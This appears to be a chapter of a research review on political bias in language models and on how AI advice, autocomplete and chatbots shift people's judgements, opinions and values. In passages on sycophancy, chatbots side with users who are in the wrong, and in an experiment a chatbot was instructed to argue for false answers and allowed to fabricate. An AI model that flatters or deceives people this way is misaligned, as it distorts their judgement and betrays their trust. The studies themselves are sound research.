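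Many political tests make the model choose between options such as "agree" and "strongly disagree", even when it would normally not take a side. If a model would normally take a side in only 7 or 8 of every 100 answers, a forced test mostly measures answers that its users wouldn't normally see. Wachter and colleagues also cite an experiment by Paul Röttger and others, in which models gave substantively different answers when they had to choose from a fixed scale. They conclude that earlier work overstated political bias.

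That conclusion is too broad for a pilot study of two models that are long out of date. A model that avoids direct questions can still lean politically in its other answers. It might give no opinion on whether taxes should rise but describe one party's politicians more warmly than the other's, which is what Buyl and colleagues tried to detect. Avoidance is not neutral in origin either, because developers usually train models to do it. When Wachter and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on liberal or conservative texts, it avoided fewer than 2 percent of the statements.

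In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the conservative Manhattan Institute, Rozado (2025) accepts that political tests are a poor guide to ordinary use and combines them with three other measures. These are how a model's vocabulary compares with that of Democrats and Republicans in Congress, the political leaning of its policy recommendations, and how positively it writes about public figures. On all four measures, the chatbots of the time leaned left on average.

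The ranking of individual models is less certain. Rozado placed GPT-4o among the most left-leaning chatbots, not far from Gemini. Buyl and colleagues found GPT-4o to be closer to Grok, which Rozado ranked among the least biased. The two studies used different public figures and scoring methods, and neither can be called the correct measure of a model's politics.

Forced choices are still useful because they are easy to repeat, and they let Liu and colleagues compare hundreds of trained models on identical questions. An experimenter testing whether a change in training had an effect needs a consistent measure more than a realistic one, but realism matters more for finding out what voters read when they ask a chatbot about an election.

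### Deliberate choices and inherited defaults

Comparing a base model with the finished chatbot made from it gives a better idea of where a lean came from, because both have the same developer and main training data. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, made this comparison for seven companies. In one of their scenarios, a military aircraft enters another country's airspace and is shot down, and the model has to choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and also asked which acted *less* justifiably, so that a model couldn't appear to favour a country just by preferring one option.

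The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, but the chat version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction that Bladon and Bent associated with the developer's region, which for the three Western companies meant away from China. This pattern is only suggestive, because seven coin tosses would split at least this unevenly one time in eight. Qwen was also the only one of the four Chinese chat models that clearly favoured China.

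Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found more evidence that models inherit political leanings from their training data. They sampled the datasets behind three openly documented models and used other language models to classify the documents. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.66 to 6.28. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the models' positions (*r* = 0.88), and this was already true of most base models. A correlation over eight issues can't prove that the documents caused the models' positions, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training creates political leanings from nothing.

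Both results may be right, since one concerns disputes between countries and the other concerns domestic policy. It is also uncertain whether the base models are neutral. The base models in Liu and colleagues' experiment chose the first option on at least 94.9 percent of questions. A model that did this in Bladon and Bent's test would score as neutral, because they averaged over both orders of the countries. Rozado's base models likewise looked centrist on political tests but leaned slightly left in the text they wrote. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leans that their questions don't reveal.

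Even a political lean that clearly began in post-training may not be deliberate. In Ceron and colleagues' sample, OLMo 3 had the most politically balanced main dataset but the most lopsided fine-tuning examples, with 6.28 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one. Its developers could have produced that ratio without discussing politics, for instance by collecting example answers from sources that happened to lean left. Intent is clearer for Teuken, a German model in Buyl and colleagues' comparison, because its developers said they wanted it to reflect European values.

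Many cases combine deliberate choices with unintended effects. The makers of the health-care program chose to predict cost, but nothing in the audit suggests that they wanted to disadvantage Black patients, and the disparity came from a health system they didn't design. Once an audit has revealed such an effect, leaving it in place is also a choice. Rozado points out that developers can shift a chatbot's political lean with relatively cheap fine-tuning. A company that has measured its chatbot's lean and can afford to change it is responsible for keeping it, wherever it came from.

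Marin-Llobet and colleagues want independent auditors to have access to copies of a model from successive stages of training and to information about its data sources. The copies would show at which stage a behaviour appeared. To find out whether anybody intended it, auditors would also need the instructions given to raters, the reasons for including or removing data, and the test results the developer saw before release.

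## Experiments on human judgement under AI advice

An audit can show that a model is biased, but not whether its bias spreads to the people who use it. A recruiter could ignore a slanted recommendation, but *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated output and discount evidence against it, makes this less likely. Psychologists study this tendency by giving volunteers advice that contains known errors and observing how they respond. Some volunteers accept a wrong answer on the spot. Some also make the same kind of error later, when they judge without the system. These later errors matter more for the feedback loop because they carry the bias into decisions and data made without AI.

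### A small bias in, a larger bias out

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, looked for both effects in a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In the main one, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with each array shown for half a second, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of each person's arrays were sadder, so bias here means the distance from 50 percent "sad" answers. People called 53 percent of the arrays sad overall, and the share fell with practice, from 57 percent in the first block of trials to 52 percent in the rest.

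The researchers then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, of which half were sadder. The network classified 65 percent as sad. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was right 96 percent of the time and had almost no bias. To find out where the extra bias came from, they varied the training labels:

| Training labels | Share of labels that were correct | Bias in the labels | Bias in the network |
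|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

The amplification grew as the labels became noisier, although the bias in the labels stayed at 3 points. With random labels, the faces don't help predict the answer, so a network that always answers "sad" matches 53 percent of the labels, while one that answers "sad" half the time matches only 50 percent. The network trained on random labels answered "sad" every time. With accurate labels, a network does far better by following the faces. People's labels are neither random nor fully accurate, so the network probably matched more of them by favouring "sad" whenever the faces were hard to read. This suggests that a developer could reduce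 amplification by collecting more consistent labels, even if the raters remained slightly biased.

### Working with the network, or with other people

Fifty new people first judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9 percent of them sad. They then judged 300 more, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer on 33 percent of the arrays where the network's answer differed from theirs.

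Participants' initial answers changed too, although they gave these before seeing the network's answer for each array. They called 50.7 percent of arrays sad in the first of six blocks and 61.4 percent in the last. By then they had taken on about three-quarters of the network's bias, which was large because the network had amplified the bias in its data.

Glickman and Sharot repeated the experiment with people in place of the network. Another 50 people watched the first group's answers to 100 arrays, then judged ten new ones and called 54.8 percent sad. Their answers were about as biased as the ones they had learned from. (The network had trained on far more examples, but it still amplified the bias more than people did when both learned from identical sets.) A further 50 people then worked with this group's answers. They called 51.5 percent of arrays sad, not significantly more than the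 50.6 percent when they worked alone, and their bias did not grow over time.

This comparison changes two things at once. The human partners were less biased than the network, and people knew that they were human. So the researchers ran two more versions in which they lied about the partner:

| Real source of the answers | What people were told | Switched when the partner disagreed | "Sad" answers, first to last block |
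|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | AI | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant rise |

The partner's label had a large effect on whether people deferred to it. People who believed their partner was an AI changed their answers about a third of the time, regardless of the real source of the partner's answers. Both the label and the real source affected how fast people's own bias grew. People picked up even a slight human bias when they thought it came from an AI.

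Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the network on the last group's answers, so their experiment demonstrates the links from people to a model and from the model to other people, but not a full cycle. They describe a snowball effect, in which small errors become much larger ones. A second network trained on the new answers might well have been more biased than the first, but the bias might also have levelled off, depending partly on how noisy those answers were. Training that network and recruiting one more group would have tested this. The researchers also don't know how long the acquired bias lasts.

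### Moving dots and financial managers

People began the faces task with a slight bias. A second task tested whether an algorithm could create a bias. Its 120 participants watched 100 moving dots for one second and estimated what percentage had moved from left to right. They worked with three algorithms in turn. One was always correct, one gave estimates that were 25 points too high on average, and one made errors of about the same size in both directions. Participants gave their own estimate and decided how much weight to give the algorithm before they saw its answer, so they couldn't copy it.

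People overestimated by 0.6 points when working alone and by 2.7 points with the biased algorithm. The accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. Both effects were larger in follow-up groups of 50 who used a single algorithm for five blocks: people overestimated by an average of 5.0 points with the biased algorithm, and their average error fell by 3.6 points with the accurate one. People's readiness to learn from an algorithm can therefore improve or worsen their judgement, depending on the algorithm. They took on only about a fifth of the algorithm's bias in this task, far less than in the faces task.

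Afterwards, participants said that the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one. Glickman and Sharot calculate that the two had been equally influential, but this compares a change in accuracy with a change in bias, which are different quantities. They have good evidence that participants overlooked the biased algorithm's influence, but weaker evidence that the two influences were the same size.

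The last main experiment used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When the researchers asked it for photos of a financial manager, 85 percent of the images showed White men. In the United States, men of all races hold about 44 percent of these jobs. Fifty people looked at sets of six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then saw 100 sets of the generated images, for 1.5 seconds each, and repeated the task. They chose White men 32.4 percent of the time before seeing the images and 38.2 percent afterward. A control group that saw abstract patterns instead went from 28.4 to 27.3 percent.

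This result is closer to everyday life than the results with faces or dots, but it has more possible explanations. The researchers told people that the images showed financial managers and immediately asked them who looked like one, so some may have answered with the images in mind without changing their view of the profession. The study also had no group that saw equally unbalanced photographs of real managers, which might have had the same effect.

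### Biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 US volunteers to screen job applicants in 1,526 scenarios covering 16 occupations. Each scenario had five résumés: two from White men, two from Black, Asian or Hispanic men with similar qualifications, and one from an unqualified applicant. Volunteers had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Anyone who rejected the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

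In most scenarios, volunteers also saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had set these recommendations themselves. For the "moderate" bias they used the rates at which three real language models preferred White applicants, or the reverse of those rates, and for the "severe" bias the system recommended only one group. The results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager or nurse practitioner, were as follows:

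| Recommendations | How often the system favoured White applicants | How often people did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

The pattern for low-status jobs was similar. With severe bias, people favoured White applicants 85 percent of the time when the system always favoured them, and 14 percent of the time when it never did. Because the system could push people in either direction, the volunteers' own prejudices can't explain the results.

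People departed significantly from the system's rate only when its bias was severe. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe this as pushing back against bias that was "extreme and unmistakable", but the figures don't show that anyone noticed the bias. Suppose people follow the system four times out of five and otherwise favour each group equally often. With severe bias towards White applicants, people will favour those applicants 90 percent of the time, 10 points below the system's rate. With moderate bias, they will do so 69 percent of the time, only 5 points below. The same degree of independence leaves a wider gap when the bias is severe, and a wider gap is more likely to be statistically significant.

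Some volunteers rated the recommendations as unimportant after making their choices. Severe bias moved these volunteers' choices by only about 4 points when it matched common stereotypes, favouring White applicants for high-status jobs and others for low-status ones, but by 49 points when it ran against those stereotypes. They may have been on guard only against a familiar prejudice. However, this analysis was exploratory, and because the ratings came after the choices, they may partly describe what people had already done.

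The hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues is good evidence that AI advice influences decisions, which is the only link they tested. Marin-Llobet and colleagues also write that the results close "a vicious loop", in which biased decisions flow back into training data, but the experiment included no such feedback. The system was a fixed list of recommendations, no company hired anyone, and no model learned from the choices.

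### Assistants that are always wrong

The hiring volunteers never learned whether they had chosen well, and people might trust a bad system less once they saw its mistakes. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the correct answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

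The table shows the share of students who adopted the chatbot's answer in that fifth conversation. In the first two experiments, the last question was one the student had little confidence in answering. In the third, with 420 students, it was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot had to persuade them to abandon a correct answer.

| Last question | Students saw the correct answers | After four correct answers | After four wrong answers |
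|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to distrust the chatbot that was always wrong. Those who didn't see the answers trusted it about as much as the one that was always right (the difference between 38 and 48 percent is not statistically significant). Students without feedback rejected many individual errors but didn't conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. When it disagreed with them in the early conversations of the third experiment, they accepted 81 percent of its true claims but only 48 percent of its false ones.

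Feedback could also mislead students. After seeing that the chatbot had been right four times, two-thirds of them let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been about 95 percent sure of. It is sensible to trust an adviser with a good record, but doing so leaves people exposed when the adviser starts making mistakes. Students also struggled to explain a bad record. In the first experiment, those whose chatbot had given wrong answers thought it about equally likely that it was mistaken and that someone had told it to mislead them.

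A fourth experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5 with human advisers. The chatbot persuaded people in 83 percent of conversations and the humans in 65 percent. Being right in all four earlier conversations, rather than two, raised the chatbot's success rate in the last one from 55 to 90 percent, but made no significant difference for humans. The researchers didn't tell people what kind of adviser they had, but 94 percent of those who talked to the chatbot recognised it as an AI. Its messages were also about four times as long as the humans'. Unlike the false labels in the faces task, this comparison can't separate the effect of people's trust in AI from the effect of the quality of the chatbot's messages.

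The conditions were hard for the students because the researchers had picked questions that people answer correctly only about half the time, and the chatbot was trying to persuade them. An assistant that is wrong by accident might argue less skilfully or give in when challenged. But people often consult chatbots about things they can't check, and Jones and colleagues point out that feedback in ordinary life can be late, ambiguous or absent. Someone who follows bad career advice may not see the results for years, and may then blame them on the job market.

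### Warnings and the effort of disagreeing

Jones and colleagues told the students that the adviser might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but their experiments had no unwarned group, so they can't show whether this helped. Vicente and Matute (2026) made that comparison in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*. Their volunteers classified images of tissue samples as showing a fictional disease or not, according to whether the cells were mostly dark or mostly light. They classified 60 samples with suggestions from a supposed AI that repeatedly made the same kind of error, and then 25 samples alone. In an earlier study with a similar task, the researchers had found that people kept copying such errors after the AI was gone, although they could do the task well without help.

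In the first experiment, each of 175 people read either that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, that it was right 80 percent of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Emphasising the errors did more to reduce both the acceptance of wrong suggestions and the bias people carried into the samples they classified alone. In the second experiment, with 198 people, a general warning that AI can make errors and be biased also reduced this bias.

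A third experiment added a group that had no AI suggestions. The warning gave some protection, but people with AI support still made more errors than those who worked unaided. When people can already do a task well, removing a faulty system therefore works better than warning them about it. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers on the hiring study, argues against placing all the responsibility on users, because the scientists who build these systems know the risks.

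In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check supposed AI suggestions for greenhouse gas figures taken from company reports. Reviewers who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. The best predictor of accuracy was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured about a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts, but the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have been more careful people in other ways.

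Companies use this kind of review to produce training data, so every error a reviewer lets through may become a label for the next model. A developer could reduce the problem by making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept.

### From volunteers to professionals

Most participants in these experiments were online volunteers or psychology students who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task. The experiments are well suited to showing causes because the researchers randomly assigned the advice and, in most tasks, knew the right answers, which is rarely possible in a workplace. It is much less certain how large the effects would be among trained professionals, and they may not be smaller.

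Expertise should help people resist wrong AI advice. In all four of Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade, and a radiologist has better grounds for confidence than a student guessing about physics. A professional may also have more time, colleagues to consult and a licence to lose. Bonuses didn't help in Beck and colleagues' experiment, but the risk of losing a licence or being sued might, because it is a stronger incentive than a small payment. However, professionals may be tired, may have to justify overruling the system, and may have learned to trust it over months of good advice. Training doesn't make people immune to wrong advice. Vicente and Matute cite several experiments in which wrong AI suggestions led to errors in health care.

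Professionals may also have different biases from the volunteers before they see any AI advice. Without that advice, Wilson and colleagues' volunteers favoured neither racial group. Wilson and colleagues contrast this with a 2004 field experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The difference may reflect social progress, as Wilson and colleagues hope, or just that the volunteers were doing an online task rather than filling a real vacancy. If recruiters already share a system's bias, its advice may change their decisions less than it changed the volunteers', but it may also make those decisions look more objective.

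Short experiments are weakest on what happens over time. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using it. They separate four effects. In an invented example, doctors without a tool catch 80 of every 100 cases of a disease. They catch 88 on first using the tool, 83 after six months with it, and 74 if the hospital then takes it away:

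- The *immediate effect* is the change on first use, here a gain of 8 cases.
- The *habituation effect* is the further change from repeated use, here a loss of 5.
- The *global effect* compares constant use with no use at all, here a gain of 3. It is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have lost the tool with doctors who never had it, here a loss of 6.

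A one-afternoon trial would detect only the gain of 8. The faces task measured something like habituation over 300 judgements, and Vicente and Matute measured something like the skilling effect by having participants judge samples without help minutes after the AI was removed. To measure all four effects in a workplace, Wang and Baiocchi propose giving some professionals the tool throughout, never giving it to others, and starting or stopping it at different times for the rest. A hospital could do this because it eventually learns which diagnoses were right, but an employer would find it harder because it seldom learns how rejected applicants would have done.

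## Experiments on opinions and values

Researchers who study AI's effects on opinions and values can't count errors, because no one can check a person's view of the death penalty or of a quarrel with a friend the way a hospital can eventually check a diagnosis. Their experiments can show that a system changed people's views, but not that it changed them for the worse.

### Autocomplete that takes sides

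Many email programs and word processors suggest the next few words as someone types. Research on whether such suggestions change opinions began with Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They had 1,506 people write about social media, some with an assistant that favoured one side, and found that the assistant shifted both its users' posts and their later survey answers.

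*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two further experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing, and could accept them with the tab key. A third read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed a question about testing with unrelated ones.

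People who used the biased autocomplete ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote unaided. That average shift could mean that half the group moved one step, for example from "not sure" to leaning yes. The list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information alone doesn't explain the result.

Static text can still change people's attitudes. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI-written summary among their search results moved towards its stance, and moved further when it was at the top of the page than in the middle. Autocomplete may have an added effect because people work the suggested arguments into their own essays. But in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, Dolan (2026) reports that about 30 percent of participants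 accepted no suggestions and their opinions still shifted, possibly because they borrowed the ideas without the wording.

In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had asked for their opinions weeks earlier so that they could compare each person's answers before and after the writing task. This time GPT-4's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued with a constitutional argument against the death penalty. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote unaided did not.

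About three-quarters of the people who had AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Neither warning some participants about the bias beforehand nor telling others about it straight after they had written reduced the shift.

### Conversations without a recommendation

Researchers had instructed the autocomplete to argue for one side. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether chatbots could influence people's values without arguing for a side. They asked 200 US adults to advise three strangers, whose dilemmas came from Reddit posts. One stranger had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner was happy. Another had a sports scholarship, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third wanted to move out of a home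 where he provided most of the care for a disabled sibling.

After advising each stranger, participants completed a 19-item questionnaire about their own values, with ratings from 1 to 6. The main score was

personal focus = average rating of personal values − average rating of social values

Personal values include success and independence, while social values include tradition and care for others. Someone who averages 4.0 on personal values and 4.4 on social ones scores −0.4.

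Nobody used AI for the first or last dilemma. For the second, 150 people discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots were instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and not to recommend an action or promote any value.

People who used ChatGPT moved 0.43 points further towards personal values than those who read the summary. The shift was 0.38 points for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. The effect sizes (*d*, the difference divided by the standard deviation of people's scores) were 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37. After the last dilemma, the groups differed by less than 0.1 points, too little to distinguish from chance. The shift came mainly from higher ratings for values such as achievement and power, while ratings for concern for others changed little.

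This may have happened because people thought longer about the dilemma, rather than because the chatbots favoured personal values. The conversations took almost four minutes longer than reading the summary and required people to write, so the extra thinking could have made a stranger's ambitions more prominent. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and also suggest that the chatbots share a Western emphasis on personal achievement. The experiment could not test that suggestion because it did not vary the chatbots' values. Adding a group that discussed the dilemma with another person for the same length of time would help distinguish the two explanations.

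Participants' values shifted in the same direction, but neither their rankings of values nor their written advice became detectably more alike. Each person's advice shared more words with their own chatbot's messages than with a chatbot's messages to someone else about the same dilemma. The experiment could have missed some convergence, because groups of 50 are better for measuring a change in the average than a change in variety. The researchers also didn't score which option people recommended, so it is unclear whether the shift in values affected the advice.

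### Chatbots that take the user's side

People also ask chatbots about quarrels they are in, and a sycophantic chatbot will tend to tell them they did nothing wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not in the wrong in 51 percent of cases. Current models may do better or worse.

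The team then tested how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The AI either justified the person's behaviour or condemned it. The table shows how answers differed after justification, compared with condemnation:

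| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (scale of 1 to 7) | +2.04 points | +1.04 points |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (scale of 1 to 7) | −1.45 points | −0.49 points |
| Rated quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |

Willingness to repair included apologising, doing something to improve matters and changing one's own behaviour. These were intentions, and nobody checked whether participants later apologised. The paper appeared in *Science* in 2026 with more data. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the published version covers three experiments with 2,405 people and shows the same pattern of results.

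The title attributes these effects to sycophancy, but the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Suppose people rate their belief that they were right at 4 out of 7 after a neutral conversation, 4.5 after flattery, and 3.5 after criticism. The experiment would then show a one-point difference, with only half of it due to flattery.

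Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. In a study of 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues used different measures, so both results can be right, but the newer result makes it plausible that criticism accounted for part of the gap in the earlier study.

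Longer use of a sycophantic chatbot had small effects even compared with a neutral one. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with one that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The sycophantic chatbot's users rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral chatbot's users. They were also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, but they didn't spend significantly less time with other people. The researchers had chosen topics on which users might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects could be smaller in everyday conversations.

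### When approval becomes training data

Developers train models on approval, so users' liking for flattery can affect how later models behave. In a further experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was the choice of 54.6 percent, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

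A reward model trained on a log of these choices would favour answers that take the user's side, and the chatbot would learn to give more of them. The log would not include ratings from anyone else in the quarrel, such as a friend who never receives an apology. The user also rates the chatbot before finding out whether the friendship survives.

Cheng and colleagues add that companies have little commercial reason to remove a trait that brings users back. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a feedback loop in which the behaviour that distorts users' judgement also keeps them using the product.

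The experiments support the claim that flattery increases approval. None of them involved training a new model on participants' ratings, so they don't show how much more sycophantic it would have become. That would depend on who gives the ratings and what else the developer rewards. Paid raters who read a stranger's conversation may be less swayed by flattery than the person receiving it. A developer could also ask users for another rating a week later, or weight accuracy more heavily than approval.

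### Writing that becomes more American

The researchers built the sycophancy into their chatbots, although Cheng and colleagues checked that theirs sided with users about as often as commercial models did. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, instead studied a bias already present in a commercial model. They used GPT-4o to autocomplete essays by 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, without telling it to favour either culture. In a preliminary test, GPT-4o had defaulted to Western suggestions whether or not the researchers asked for American ones.

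Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and drafted an email asking their boss for leave. About half had AI suggestions. The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

The researchers converted each essay into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 being a perfect match. The average similarity between Indian and American essays was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Suggestions also moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones (*d* = 0.22) more than they moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones (*d* = 0.12). Using only the leave emails, a program could identify the writer's country 82.9 percent of the time without suggestions and 60 percent of the time with them.

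For example, one writer without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps at Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights. Another, with suggestions, wrote more about family gatherings, gifts and happiness. In an essay on biryani, a rice dish, a writer without suggestions mentioned the Malabar style, nutmeg and date chutney, while one with suggestions praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices".

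These results are evidence of a change in the essays more than in the people who wrote them. The model supplied about 53 percent of the characters in the Indian participants' assisted essays, so those essays would have become more alike even if nobody's own style had changed. The researchers didn't test for a change in style by asking people to write again without suggestions. They found little evidence that people's choices changed. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of 24 Indian participants without suggestions and 5 of 36 with them, almost the same proportion. The significance tests probably overstate the precision of the similarity scores, because the 2,784 comparisons between unaided essays came from only 53 people.

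The text still matters to the feedback loop because it can become training data. Indian participants accepted 25 percent of the suggestions in a typical task, compared with 19 percent for Americans, but they also edited suggestions in more of their tasks. A company that counted acceptances as approval would conclude that its product suited Indian writers better and would overlook their corrections.

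### How long the changes last

Most of these experiments ended within an hour, but *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) followed participants for two weeks. The 53 participants, all in Hong Kong, rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. For half the acts, a chatbot then argued for a more lenient judgement if the person had given a rating above 5, and for a stricter one if the rating was below 5. For the other half, participants had a neutral conversation.

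Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.48 to 6.98 after the conversation and to 6.81 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67, although this result comes from only 26 people. Ratings after neutral conversations did not change significantly. The ratings two weeks later did not differ significantly from those right after the conversation, although Teng and colleagues write that the effect grew stronger over that time.

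The design also makes the effect hard to separate from *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme answers to be less extreme when someone answers again. A person who rates an act 8 out of 9 in a harsh mood may rate it 7 on another day without hearing any argument. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is also the direction of this drift. The acts in the neutral conversations already had average ratings near the middle, so they would show little drift. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out, but a chatbot that sometimes argued for more extreme ratings would be a clearer test.

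The experiments differ in what they measured, where the bias came from and how long they followed people:

| Experiment | What changed | Source of the bias | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions on public issues | Researchers' instructions | Soon after writing |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priority given to personal values | No planted bias | After the next dilemma, when the shift had faded |
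| Cheng and colleagues | Belief in being right and willingness to repair a conflict | Researchers' instructions | Soon after the conversation |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week experiment | Social satisfaction and where people seek advice | Researchers' instructions | At the end of three weeks of use |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Content and style of essays | The product itself | While people used the suggestions |
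| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements of particular acts | Researchers' instructions | Two weeks later |

The shift in values may have faded while the shift in moral judgements lasted because the final tasks differed. Rahman and colleagues, whose chatbots had not argued for a position, gave participants a new dilemma. Teng and colleagues asked about the same acts again, so people could recall the chatbot's arguments or their own previous answers. An argument about favouritism still applies when the same question is asked again, but a brief emphasis on ambition may not carry over to someone else's problem. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

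None of these experiments shows the kind of preference drift that the mathematical models assume. The three-week experiment comes closest, since participants became relatively more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice. However, they were still using it when they answered.

### Warnings about opinions and warnings about errors

Warnings reduced the errors that people picked up from a faulty AI when classifying tissue samples, but had no measurable effect against biased autocomplete. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings against sycophancy by having 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some people saw no label, while others saw one of three banners. The first said that the chatbot was AI, the second added that it might agree with them when they were wrong, and the third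 added that such agreement could harm their relationships and well-being.

The label that only identified the chatbot as AI had no detectable effect. The two stronger labels reduced trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the label and the kind of trust. Neither significantly changed people's belief that they were right or their willingness to repair the conflict.

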